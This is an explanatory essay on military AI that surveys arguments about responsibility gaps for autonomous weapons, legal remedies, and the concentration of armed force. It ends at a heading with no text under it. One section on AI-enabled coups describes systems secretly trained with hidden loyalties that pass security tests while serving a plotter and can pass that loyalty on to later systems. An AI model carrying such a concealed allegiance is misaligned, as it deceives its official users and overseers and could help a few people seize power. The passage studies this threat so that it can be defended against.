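Matthias begins with ordinary machines, which come with a manual that describes what they will do. An operator who uses such a machine as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, it is faulty and the manufacturer is responsible. Responsibility can't be assigned this way when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a great deal of money.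 The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, makes a similar argument about weapons. Put together, the two run as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for a death only if that person had enough control over what caused it, including knowledge of the relevant facts.
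2. The more a weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control whom it kills.
3. The commander who sends it into action loses control in the same way.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. A sufficiently autonomous weapon can therefore kill people wrongfully when there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically has this result.

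Matthias stops at the fifth step. He thinks society can't do without learning machines, so he calls for new moral and legal rules to deal with the gap. Sparrow takes the sixth step and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

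The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may also have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. If the aircraft acted on what it had learned since leaving the factory, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

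The commander is a more natural person to hold responsible. An artillery officer knows that some shells land off target and is responsible for the people they kill, and Sparrow accepts that the same applies to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who can make enough decisions to escape the commander's control but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment.

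The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, holding someone responsible includes being able to punish them, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. Someone could dismantle the machine, but it is hard to see how that would punish it. If it could suffer so much that punishing it by mistake would be a serious wrong, it would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would then matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for sending a machine.

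The last step depends on Sparrow's view that respect for an enemy requires somebody to take responsibility for the decision to kill, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. Accidents sometimes make this impossible in any war, but the objection is to a weapon that routinely does so.

### Which premise matters most, and which weapons it covers

The argument depends most on the premise that the commander is not responsible. Few people think a robot should stand trial, and most would accept that a careful programmer is not to blame for everything a customer's weapon does. If accepting a known risk is enough to make the commander responsible, there is no gap in responsibility.

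Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in a hundred times, and each attack is independent of the others. A commander who orders a hundred attacks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The commander can expect a mistake without knowing which attack will go wrong or who will die. Matthias denies that such figures settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well does not guarantee that any particular lift will. But an artillery officer has only the same sort of knowledge, and hardly anyone thinks this excuses the officer.

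The comparison with artillery seems right for a weapon with a stable error rate measured in similar conditions. It is less convincing if the error rate changes as the weapon learns, or when the army moves it from open desert to a city, because the commander then doesn't know how large a risk they are accepting. Sparrow's argument requires more than an unknown risk. It requires a machine that really chooses, and Sparrow admits that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious". A reader who doubts that software chooses in that sense can accept that blame requires control and still reject the conclusion that no one can be held responsible.

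Sparrow says that the responsibility argument doesn't cover the weapons of 2007. A Phalanx or a Harpy follows rules that engineers wrote, and Matthias points out that people can inspect and correct explicit rules. Neural networks are harder to inspect. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, separates systems whose training ends before deployment from those that continue to learn in use. If training ends before deployment, lawyers and engineers can test the same system that the army will use, although it may still fail in a situation that the tests missed. A system that learns in the field may have changed since its review. The argument therefore applies most clearly to weapons that learn during operations. Sparrow himself later argued, in *Robots and respect* (2016), that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some specific settings.

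This view applies to decision-support systems only if its argument about control succeeds. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for a time. But he gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but can't realistically check the label. If the label is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame.

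### The gap in criminal law

If nobody foresaw a machine's error, nobody had the intent or the knowledge that the Rome Statute normally requires for criminal liability. Zamani adds in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that foreseeing the error may not be enough for liability either. In the case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the International Criminal Court declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harm and accept the risk. On that reading, a commander could know that a weapon sometimes mistakes lorries for rocket launchers, use it anyway, and still lack the required state of mind.

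The critics have a stronger case than the lorry. A soldier's honest mistake would not be a war crime either, so replacing the soldier with a machine removes nobody's liability. The gap appears when a person in the machine's place would have been guilty, as in Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. A pilot who bombed them would have meant to kill people whom the law protects. When an autonomous aircraft bombs them, the commander and the programmer may have had no such intention, and a court can't convict the aircraft.

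Command responsibility doesn't easily fill this gap, because it depends on a subordinate's crime and a machine can't commit one. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes that a commander's relation to a weapon operating independently is hardly one of effective control over subordinates, but it also argues that courts could adapt the doctrine. Zamani also sees a problem with the test of what a commander "should have known". Officers learn from experience how frightened or vengeful soldiers behave, but they may have no comparable sense of when a neural network will fail.

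GIGA emphasises the number of people involved. Programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators each know part of how a weapon works, and perhaps none knows enough to be guilty. Unlike Matthias's problem, this one could arise with a machine that never learns. A defence ministry could reduce it by keeping better records and assigning duties more clearly, but that would not make a learning weapon predictable.

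### Blame that falls on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

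Elish studied civilian accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators failed to realise that a valve had stuck open. The light on their panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had actually closed. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. Elish finds that public accounts of both accidents focused more on the people at the controls than on the design of the systems they were using.

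These cases can't show how often armies do the same, but a weapons operator with ten seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. If the strike kills civilians, investigators will find the operator's approval in the log, but the choice of threshold, the training data and the decision to allow only ten seconds may be much harder to trace to anybody. At a 2023 summit in The Hague, 57 countries endorsed a call to action affirming that humans must remain responsible for decisions made with AI. If governments don't also give operators the time and information to refuse, investigators could end up using that principle only to assign blame.

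Elish's finding about who receives blame is compatible with Matthias and Sparrow's arguments about who deserves it. Sparrow expected armies to make the commanding officer responsible by rule, and objected that this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control.

### AI advice on going to war

Political leaders could face a similar problem when they decide whether to start a war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect that decision. Automated defences might start the fighting themselves, for example if underwater drones from two navies met and one mistook a warning shot for an attack and returned fire. Leaders might also use decision-support systems to predict what an enemy will do and to compare possible responses. Erskine and Miller call the prospect speculative, but companies have reportedly tested software that tries to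 predict military aggression.

Speed usually matters less here than in air defence. A cabinet considering an invasion often has weeks and can ask for a second opinion, but a president responding to a nuclear warning may have only minutes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough, because a leader could formally remain in the loop while endorsing recommendations that neither the leader nor any adviser can understand or audit.

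A precise forecast can also give leaders false confidence. One traditional condition for a just war is a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that predictive models can't be expected to judge this, because success means something different in each war, and morale and luck are hard to turn into data. In Vietnam, American officials relied heavily on enemy body counts and underestimated their opponents' will to continue. Renic suggests that before NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, a model would have correctly predicted a quick military victory. But the prediction would have been a poor guide to whether to intervene, because the Libyan state collapsed afterwards.

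Neither war involved modern AI, so they illustrate the danger but do not show that AI would increase it. Leaders also misjudge wars without such help. Renic acknowledges that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. If a model gave an invasion a low chance of success, that might dissuade leaders who would otherwise have invaded out of anger or pride. This would depend on whether they used the model to test their plans or to justify them.

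Blame is easier to assign for an invasion than for a drone strike, because a head of government has plainly decided to invade. The reason for the decision may be harder to establish. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British inquiry could examine the government's stated case for war and the intelligence behind it. If ministers had relied on an AI model whose workings nobody could reconstruct, the inquiry could have found the model's recommendation but not the reasoning that produced it.

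## The view that commanders and states remain responsible

Those who disagree with the critics argue that a commander remains responsible for what an autonomous weapon does after launch. They base responsibility on decisions that people make beforehand, such as which weapon to buy, how thoroughly to test it, and where and when to send it. If an army can't name anyone who answers for a strike, they blame how the army is organised.

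*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (May 2026), a chapter by Filler from a US defence study centre, attributes any responsibility gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Filler gives the example of the captain of a US Navy ship who is asleep when the crew negligently collides with another vessel. The captain still loses the command, because the job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without supervision.

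Filler treats a machine's unpredictability as a reason to blame the people who use it, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse them. Under the law of war, commanders are expected to foresee, within reason, the effects of their weapons. Commanders who don't understand how a system will behave in a particular place therefore shouldn't use it there, and if they do, they are to blame for that decision. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also disputes Matthias's premise, arguing that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm.

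The naval example supports dismissing commanders better than it supports imprisoning them. A captain who loses a ship has not necessarily committed a crime, and a navy can reasonably set a lower standard for removing officers than a court sets for convicting them. The rule shows that an army can always dismiss somebody, but not that somebody always deserves blame for the deaths, which was Sparrow's question.

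Filler agrees with the critics that layers of software and confidence scores can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a procedure, rather than they themselves, authorised the killing. But Filler thinks that commanders must also answer for refusing to use AI where it could reasonably have spared civilians.

### Control through decisions before launch

Wood (2026), writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends the hardest case for this view, a weapon that nobody can stop once it is on its way. The argument runs as follows:

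1. Control doesn't require the power to intervene at the moment of the strike. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and soldiers who lay an anti-tank mine may be far away when it explodes, yet armies can use both responsibly.
2. An autonomous weapon carries out rules that people have given it. What matters is who sets those rules (the "policy loop"), rather than who is present when the weapon applies them (the "firing loop").
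3. Before launch, people can narrow what the weapon is able to do through its equipment, the time and place of its use, and its criteria for a target.
4. If they know the weapon well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do inside those limits, it carries out their decision. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".
5. A remaining risk of error doesn't remove their control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even though civilians may be inside.
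6. The people who deploy the weapon therefore remain responsible for what it does.

Most of the practical work happens in the third step. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when tanks may move but farmers are probably at home. Engineers can give it a short range or make it switch itself off after an hour. Staff can load a list of markings that identify objects it must never attack.

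A commander can also require several sensors to agree. If a radar sensor and an acoustic sensor each misidentified one bulldozer in ten as a tank, and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the error rate to one in a hundred. But a bulldozer is both heavy and loud, so the two sensors will often misidentify the same one. The improvement could therefore be much smaller, and only tests with actual bulldozers would measure it.

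Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. By excluding those weapons, Wood concedes the case in which Matthias and Sparrow are most convincing. The remaining dispute is mainly about weapons whose training has ended but whose behaviour in a new city nobody has tested. The fourth step may fail for these weapons because it requires somebody to know what the weapon will do, and that knowledge may be split among many people.

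Even if a person controls every strike, as Wood argues, it does not follow that someone deserves punishment for every mistaken one. If the soldier with the grenade took a reasonable risk and killed a child hiding in the building, the soldier would have caused the death and would have to account for it, but few people would call it murder.

Wood is more worried about software that only advises. An officer who sees a recommendation before forming a view may defer to it, which makes the system "will-offloading" even if the officer approves every strike. This reverses the usual view that keeping a human in the loop is safer. Wood argues that anyone planning a mission for an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about bystanders and errors, whereas an officer working through a queue of targets may never do so. The contrast is less sharp in practice. Wood accepts that better design and training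 can keep officers thinking when they use advisory software, and a commander who launches a weapon on the manufacturer's default settings has also handed over a good deal of judgement.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines to an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, feels no fear or anger and reliably does what he intends. Heller (2023) cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

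Heller makes the same comparison for accountability. Bo summarizes and then disputes his argument in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Heller argues that soldiers' honest mistakes and missile malfunctions already kill civilians without anybody having committed a crime, so an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects the gap to be smaller if machines misidentify fewer targets.

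Whether autonomous weapons widen the responsibility gap depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose that over a thousand missions soldiers kill civilians ten times by honest mistake and once on purpose, while autonomous weapons kill civilians four times, always by mistake. Using autonomous weapons would reduce the number of killings that no court can punish from ten to four, but it would also reduce the share that a court could punish from one in eleven to none. If these invented figures were accurate, it would be strange to prefer the soldiers, who kill civilians seven more times, because a court could punish one of those killings.

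Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, doubts that anyone can supply such figures. Developers measure accuracy on a sample of data, which may be a poor guide to the next battle, and statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking. There is also no agreement on how high an error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate.

Her main objection is that human and machine errors can't be counted separately. Most armed forces plan to use people and machines together, so their errors are linked. Suppose engineers decide that frequent changes of telephone number are a sign of a fighter, software flags a man partly for that reason, and an officer approves the strike after a few seconds. The man's death results from the assumption, the match and the approval together, so it can't sensibly be recorded as either a human error or a machine error.

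Bo also does not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The analyst may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander may believe the information was good, and both can blame the deaths on poor intelligence. In Bo's view, calling such deaths "mistakes" can hide failures of the whole system, and AI adds more places for those failures to occur.

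Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that some states will use these weapons to replace soldiers directly, and gives Ukraine as an example. Where people and machines do work together, he thinks only evidence can show whether the software improves their decisions. He expects machines to outperform soldiers in the air and at sea long before they do in dense cities, where they may never outperform them. He also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. This is a substantial concession, because if Bo is right about the missing statistics, few states could meet that burden today.

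*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) proposes a better comparison, between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. This keeps Heller's question while accepting Bo's point about teams. An army could partly test it by giving two units the same exercise, but the result would concern how many civilians die. Heller says little in his 2025 reply about who should answer for those deaths, and he has not responded to Bo's proposals on that subject.

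### Accountability in the unit

If people and machines act as a team, one option is to hold the team accountable. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with an idea from mission command, a doctrine with Prussian origins that many Western armies say they follow. Under mission command, leaders tell their subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits on risk, and let them decide how. A machine could receive its task in the same way. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested writing instructions for a weapon in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

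Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", meaning in its whole system of training, orders and rules. Whether one operator had time to press a stop button would matter much less. They add that the deployment of a weapon always results from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

Their example is an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the radio link fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it when the message arrives.

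This approach is reasonable for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. If a drone has orders to ask before it attacks near houses, and attacks anyway because the link is down, approval afterwards does not protect the people in the houses. Wood's argument would not apply to such a drone either, because the argument relies on limits that hold after launch. Mission command among people has a further safeguard, since an army can court-martial a subordinate who exceeds an order. When the subordinate is a machine, the officer who gave the order must also answer for how the machine carried it out.

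Another danger is that nobody in an accountable unit is personally accountable. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests asking whether a technology will increase or reduce the degree to which anyone in the organisation answers for harm. Unit accountability passes that test only if the army names the responsible people in advance. Filler proposes dividing responsibility so that developers answer for foreseeable flaws and biases in the design, operators for judgements about the situation, commanders for authorising the weapon's use, and states for the rules and institutions around it.

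### Remedies that don't depend on a guilty operator

State responsibility is the oldest remedy. As the legal website Rethinking SLIC points out, it doesn't depend on a guilty mind, but it requires a breach of the law. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, calls this a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm, however many civilians suffer it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof first approached the problem through autonomous weapons, warning in *War Torts* (2016) that such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and modern tort law developed alongside the dangerous machinery of the Industrial Revolution. The 2016 proposal would have made states liable for "war torts", which Crootof defined as serious violations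 of the law of war. The 2022 version would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

Crootof aims to compensate victims and give states a reason to reduce harm. An army that pays for every mistaken strike has a reason to buy better sensors and avoid busy roads, although a rich one might treat the payments as a running cost. Human Rights Watch (2015) objected to relying on civil liability for fully autonomous weapons because it carries less condemnation than a criminal conviction and most victims would find it hard to sue a user or manufacturer. An international scheme could make claims easier, but states would have to create it, and those that fight most often would expect to make the largest payments.

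Better records would help with any of these claims. Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs that trace each lethal outcome to the people who authorised it. A log can preserve the target profile, the sensor readings and the options that the system rejected, which is more than a frightened soldier is likely to remember. But Filler insists that tracing a decision is different from holding someone to account for it. A log may also record that a neural network scored a vehicle at 93 per cent but not why. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, proposes a mechanism to impute accountability when its ordinary forms fail. This would ensure that someone is held accountable, but it might be a person who could not have prevented the harm.

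The remaining remedy is to punish the people who authorise deployment. Bo expects criminal law to focus less on whether anyone intended to hit civilians and more on whether they knew of the risk, and to cover failures to supervise. Programmers might then be liable, and perhaps the officials who carry out legal reviews of new weapons. Crootof (2016) thinks nobody should face criminal liability without recklessness. A law against recklessly authorising a weapon would respect that limit. The International Criminal Court's reading of its statute in the Katanga case leaves little room for such an offence there, but national parliaments could create one.

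### One mistaken strike under each remedy

In the earlier example, a drone mistakes a lorry full of civilians for a rocket launcher. Suppose tests had shown that it makes this error with one long lorry in fifty, independently each time. Its commander sends it over a stretch of road for two hours at night.

In one version, the commander has checked the traffic and expects a single lorry, so the chance of a mistaken strike is 2 per cent. In another, the commander has read a report that forty lorries will carry families out of a nearby town that night and launches the drone anyway, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The weapon is the same in both versions, and the difference lies entirely in a decision made before launch, as one would expect from Wood's argument.

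| Remedy | Who pays | Who is punished | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State responsibility** | The state, if the commander was careless; probably nobody if the commander took every feasible precaution | Nobody | Which court can hear the claim |
| **War torts (2022 version)** | The state, in both versions | Nobody | Whether any person did wrong |
| **Records of target selection** | Nobody, without a further claim | Nobody, without a further case | Why the network matched this lorry, and who may see the log |
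| **Liability for authorising deployment** | The convicted commander, if a court orders it | The careless commander, where the law covers recklessness | Who answers for the careful commander's strike |

The army could also remove either commander from their post, as the navy does with the sleeping captain. The families might sue the manufacturer, but if the drone performed as its tests predicted, they would struggle to show a defect. They would have a stronger case if the company had hidden the error rate from the army, but it would then be hard to blame the commander.

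In the case of the careful commander, no individual seems to deserve punishment, and the decision to fly a single night's mission looks defensible. But an army that flies a hundred such missions has an 87 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike, even if every commander is careful. Whoever approved the programme therefore accepted that it would probably kill civilians, although each commander accepted only a small risk. Of these remedies, only the wider version of war torts would reliably make the state pay compensation for the results of that decision.

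## The view that AI concentrates armed force in fewer states and fewer people

Holding a state accountable for mistaken strikes requires a court or parliament that the state can't ignore. Another view of military AI is that such checks will weaken because fewer states and fewer people will control armed force. One version of this view is that a few rich states will build AI-enabled forces that the rest can't match. The other is that a leader who commands armed machines will no longer need soldiers and police who are willing to obey. Either claim could be true without the other. If fifty countries had equally good robot armies, each obeying one person, no state would dominate the others, but within each country one person would control nearly all the armed force.

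### Money, organisation and who adopts a new way of fighting

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, offers an "adoption-capacity theory" that can be used to judge whether AI concentrates armed force in fewer states. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the equipment, and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate. The amount of money needed depends on the unit price and on whether civilians also buy the technology, since commercial demand spreads it faster. The organisational change is hardest when it alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of its senior people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

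The cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* show how the two requirements combine:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft-carrier warfare** | High | High | Very few navies; many others bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers |
| **Nuclear weapons** | High, though falling | Low | Mainly the major powers; many states that could have built a bomb relied on an alliance with the United States |
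| **Suicide bombing** | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA |

An innovation that is expensive but easy to absorb helps the states that are already strongest, while one that demands a lot of organisational change can hurt them. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it first saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The theory predicts that a few powers will end up with a costly and disruptive innovation, but they may not be today's leading powers.

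Horowitz's theory of how organisations adopt technology explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object that he measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, when its size would have been a better guide. Armies present a similar difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) concedes that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

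### Large command systems and early leads

The 2018 article compares AI with electricity rather than with a weapon, so the theory has to be applied to one use at a time. Software that recognises objects in video has many civilian versions and doesn't threaten anybody's career. Horowitz thinks a system would be different if it coordinated a whole operation at machine speed, matching sensors to targets and targets to weapons across air, land and sea. Few businesses need such a system.

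Software need not be the main expense of military AI. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) values the Maven programme at $1.5 billion, which many medium-sized states could afford. But the software is of little use without satellites, drones, secure networks and long-range missiles to connect, and few states have all of these in quantity.

The organisational demands are also heavy. Horowitz expects armed forces to need new occupations, and to promote officers who understand both military operations and how particular AI systems work. The separate careers planned for the US Autonomous Warfare Command are one such change. Horowitz sees a sign of resistance in the US Navy's response to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on it and bought a drone tanker to refuel crewed jets.

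Large command systems therefore look more like aircraft carriers than rifles. Horowitz expected that military AI without civilian equivalents would cause upheaval among the great powers but would not help other states catch up with them. He deduced this from the theory, and the wars so far fit it only loosely. During its 2023 counteroffensive, Ukraine used Palantir's software to track Russian positions in real time. Ukraine lacked the money and decades of preparation that the theory would require, but it could use a system that an American company had already built, although a state in that position can lose the capability if others withdraw it.

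In *AI warfare and power*, Marriage describes a related pattern, in which people and companies in rich countries own military AI while armed forces use and refine it in places such as Yemen, Pakistan and Palestine. This is a fair description of who owns the technology, but it doesn't show that AI has widened the gap between rich countries and others, because rich countries also owned most earlier generations of advanced weapons.

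A further argument is that an early lead grows by itself. A force that uses its system in operations records what the sensors detected and what happened next, and its engineers can train the next version on those records. With more computing power, they can train and test new versions sooner. Integrating sources of information also makes each new one more valuable, because it can be checked against all the others. Ten sources allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and twenty allow 190. Horowitz accepts that if computing costs exclude all but the wealthiest countries and companies, advanced AI could add to the advantage they already have.

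Each part of this argument has problems. Many of those 190 comparisons would be useless. States get combat records by fighting, not by being wealthy, and the records go out of date when the enemy changes its methods, as Lindsay pointed out about military data in general. Computing power gives less protection than it seems to, because running a trained model takes far less of it than training one. Horowitz notes that the difference between a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would be software. A spy who copied that software would get much of the benefit of the original investment, but would not get an air force that knows how to use it.

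The leader's advantage also depends on the pace of progress. If a follower is always *L* months behind and performance doubles every *D* months, the leader's system is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as good. With a six-month lag, the leader's system is 1.4 times as good if performance doubles every year, and eight times as good if it doubles every two months. In 2018 Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would gain a lead so large that others could not catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a future in which a country might gain such a lead, and points out that the attempt could itself cause a war. If the United States seemed about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might have reason to use force to prevent it while China still could.

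Because of nuclear weapons, superior AI might bring less coercive power than these ratios suggest. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz argues that a country able to retaliate after any attack can still deter an opponent who fights at machine speed. He worries more about nuclear states that doubt they could retaliate, such as North Korea. They might decide to launch on the first warning of an attack, or authorise officers in advance to launch without further orders. An AI lead would probably bring the most coercive power over countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally.

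### Why rulers have needed soldiers

The claim about rulers starts from the fact that no ruler can put down an uprising alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this limits a government. If a government does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits soldiers and police, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse a particular order, individually or as a whole force.

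*The democratic offset* (Thumfart, 2023) links the same dependence to the rise of democracy. Affordable, accurate muskets helped to end the feudal elites' monopoly on violence, and democracies later proved good at raising mass armies and giving people a reason to fight. Thumfart warns that fully autonomous forces, if they ever exist, would fight without such a reason and would obey even a government that had lost its legitimacy. In Weber's account, rulers built the modern state partly by taking the means of war away from their vassals, and with autonomous forces they would take them away from soldiers as well.

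State control of force could survive all this with its three conditions still met, but there would no longer be a chance that someone who has to carry out an order will refuse.

A ruler could benefit from automating only part of an army. If a crackdown needs the obedience of ten unit commanders, and each is 90 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If machines do most of the work and only two commanders are needed, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, so the actual figures would differ, but needing fewer commanders would still make a crackdown easier to carry out.

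### How a small group could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three mechanisms by which a few people, or one person, might use advanced AI to seize a state.

**Systems loyal to one person.** A head of government or a senior commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey that individual. At present, an illegal order from a president has to pass through people who can consult a lawyer, delay the order, leak it or resign. A system that follows the person at the top does none of these things. A military could introduce such systems openly, if it bought machines that obey the chain of command and did not consider what they should do when the person at its head breaks the law. The machines might not have to outnumber the rest of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other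 forces from intervening.

Somebody inside an AI company or a government project could give a system a **hidden loyalty** by training it to serve them while appearing to serve its official users. The system could pass its security tests and be installed by the armed forces. If it also helps to design later systems, it may pass the loyalty on, and a single act of sabotage could then affect many weapons that the saboteur never touched. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists foreign hackers among those who might take over an automated force. A cyberattack on such a force could give the attacker control of its weapons, which would be more useful to them than disabling the weapons.

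In the exclusive access scenario, a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computer systems. A conspiracy normally has to recruit experts, any of whom may report it, but these plotters can get the expertise from copies of a model. They don't need an automated army at the start, because they can use these advantages to gain power until a coup is possible.

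Each mechanism is available to people in a different kind of position. A president can use formal authority to demand loyal systems but may not know how to hide a loyalty in a model, while an engineer may be able to hide one without having any authority to give military orders. The paper therefore proposes different defences: rules about whom government systems may serve, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the strongest models.

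All of this is a forecast, based on how earlier coups worked and on the assumption that AI will be more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. Its strongest point is that plotters have always needed many helpers. How completely AI can replace those helpers is much less certain.

### Losing the power to refuse without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome without conspirators. A government automates part of its army to keep up with a rival that has done so. It automates administration because software costs less than officials, who may also take bribes or build independent power bases. Better surveillance lets it predict unrest and stop protests before they grow. Each decision is defensible, and each AI system may do exactly what its operators want.

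Meanwhile the government depends less on its citizens as soldiers and, if AI produces most of the country's wealth, as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that can ignore public opinion because they live on oil revenue. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would have less to fear from the public.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, so an audit for hidden loyalties would find nothing. The pressure to adopt AI is strongest in military affairs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will see faster and possibly cheaper AI systems as replacements for people, and that declining to adopt them may look irresponsible. It proposes that countries could reach agreement by each insisting that its adversaries keep their forces under human control, because an enemy's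 soldiers at least have some compassion.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must explain why the available means of correction would fail. For armed force, Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this, because automation weakens two of those means, soldiers' refusal and popular revolt. They have less of an answer for the early stages, when a parliament that refuses to fund robotic riot police still has human soldiers and officials to carry out its decisions. A parliament would be wise to act during that period.

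Some of what they describe has already been observed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in countries with different kinds of government and finds that similar design choices add to coercive capacity in all of them. These choices include merging large databases, joining civilian administration to military infrastructure, and leaving gaps in oversight. The systems did not have to be accurate or advanced to have this effect. But merging databases mostly helps a government find people, and the government usually still needs police officers to arrest them.

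Robots that replace soldiers in combat are at an earlier stage. According to Severini, a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024 using only ground vehicles and aerial drones, with none of its soldiers on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, which removed most of the danger to them, but the brigade still needed their cooperation.

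### When troops refused to fire

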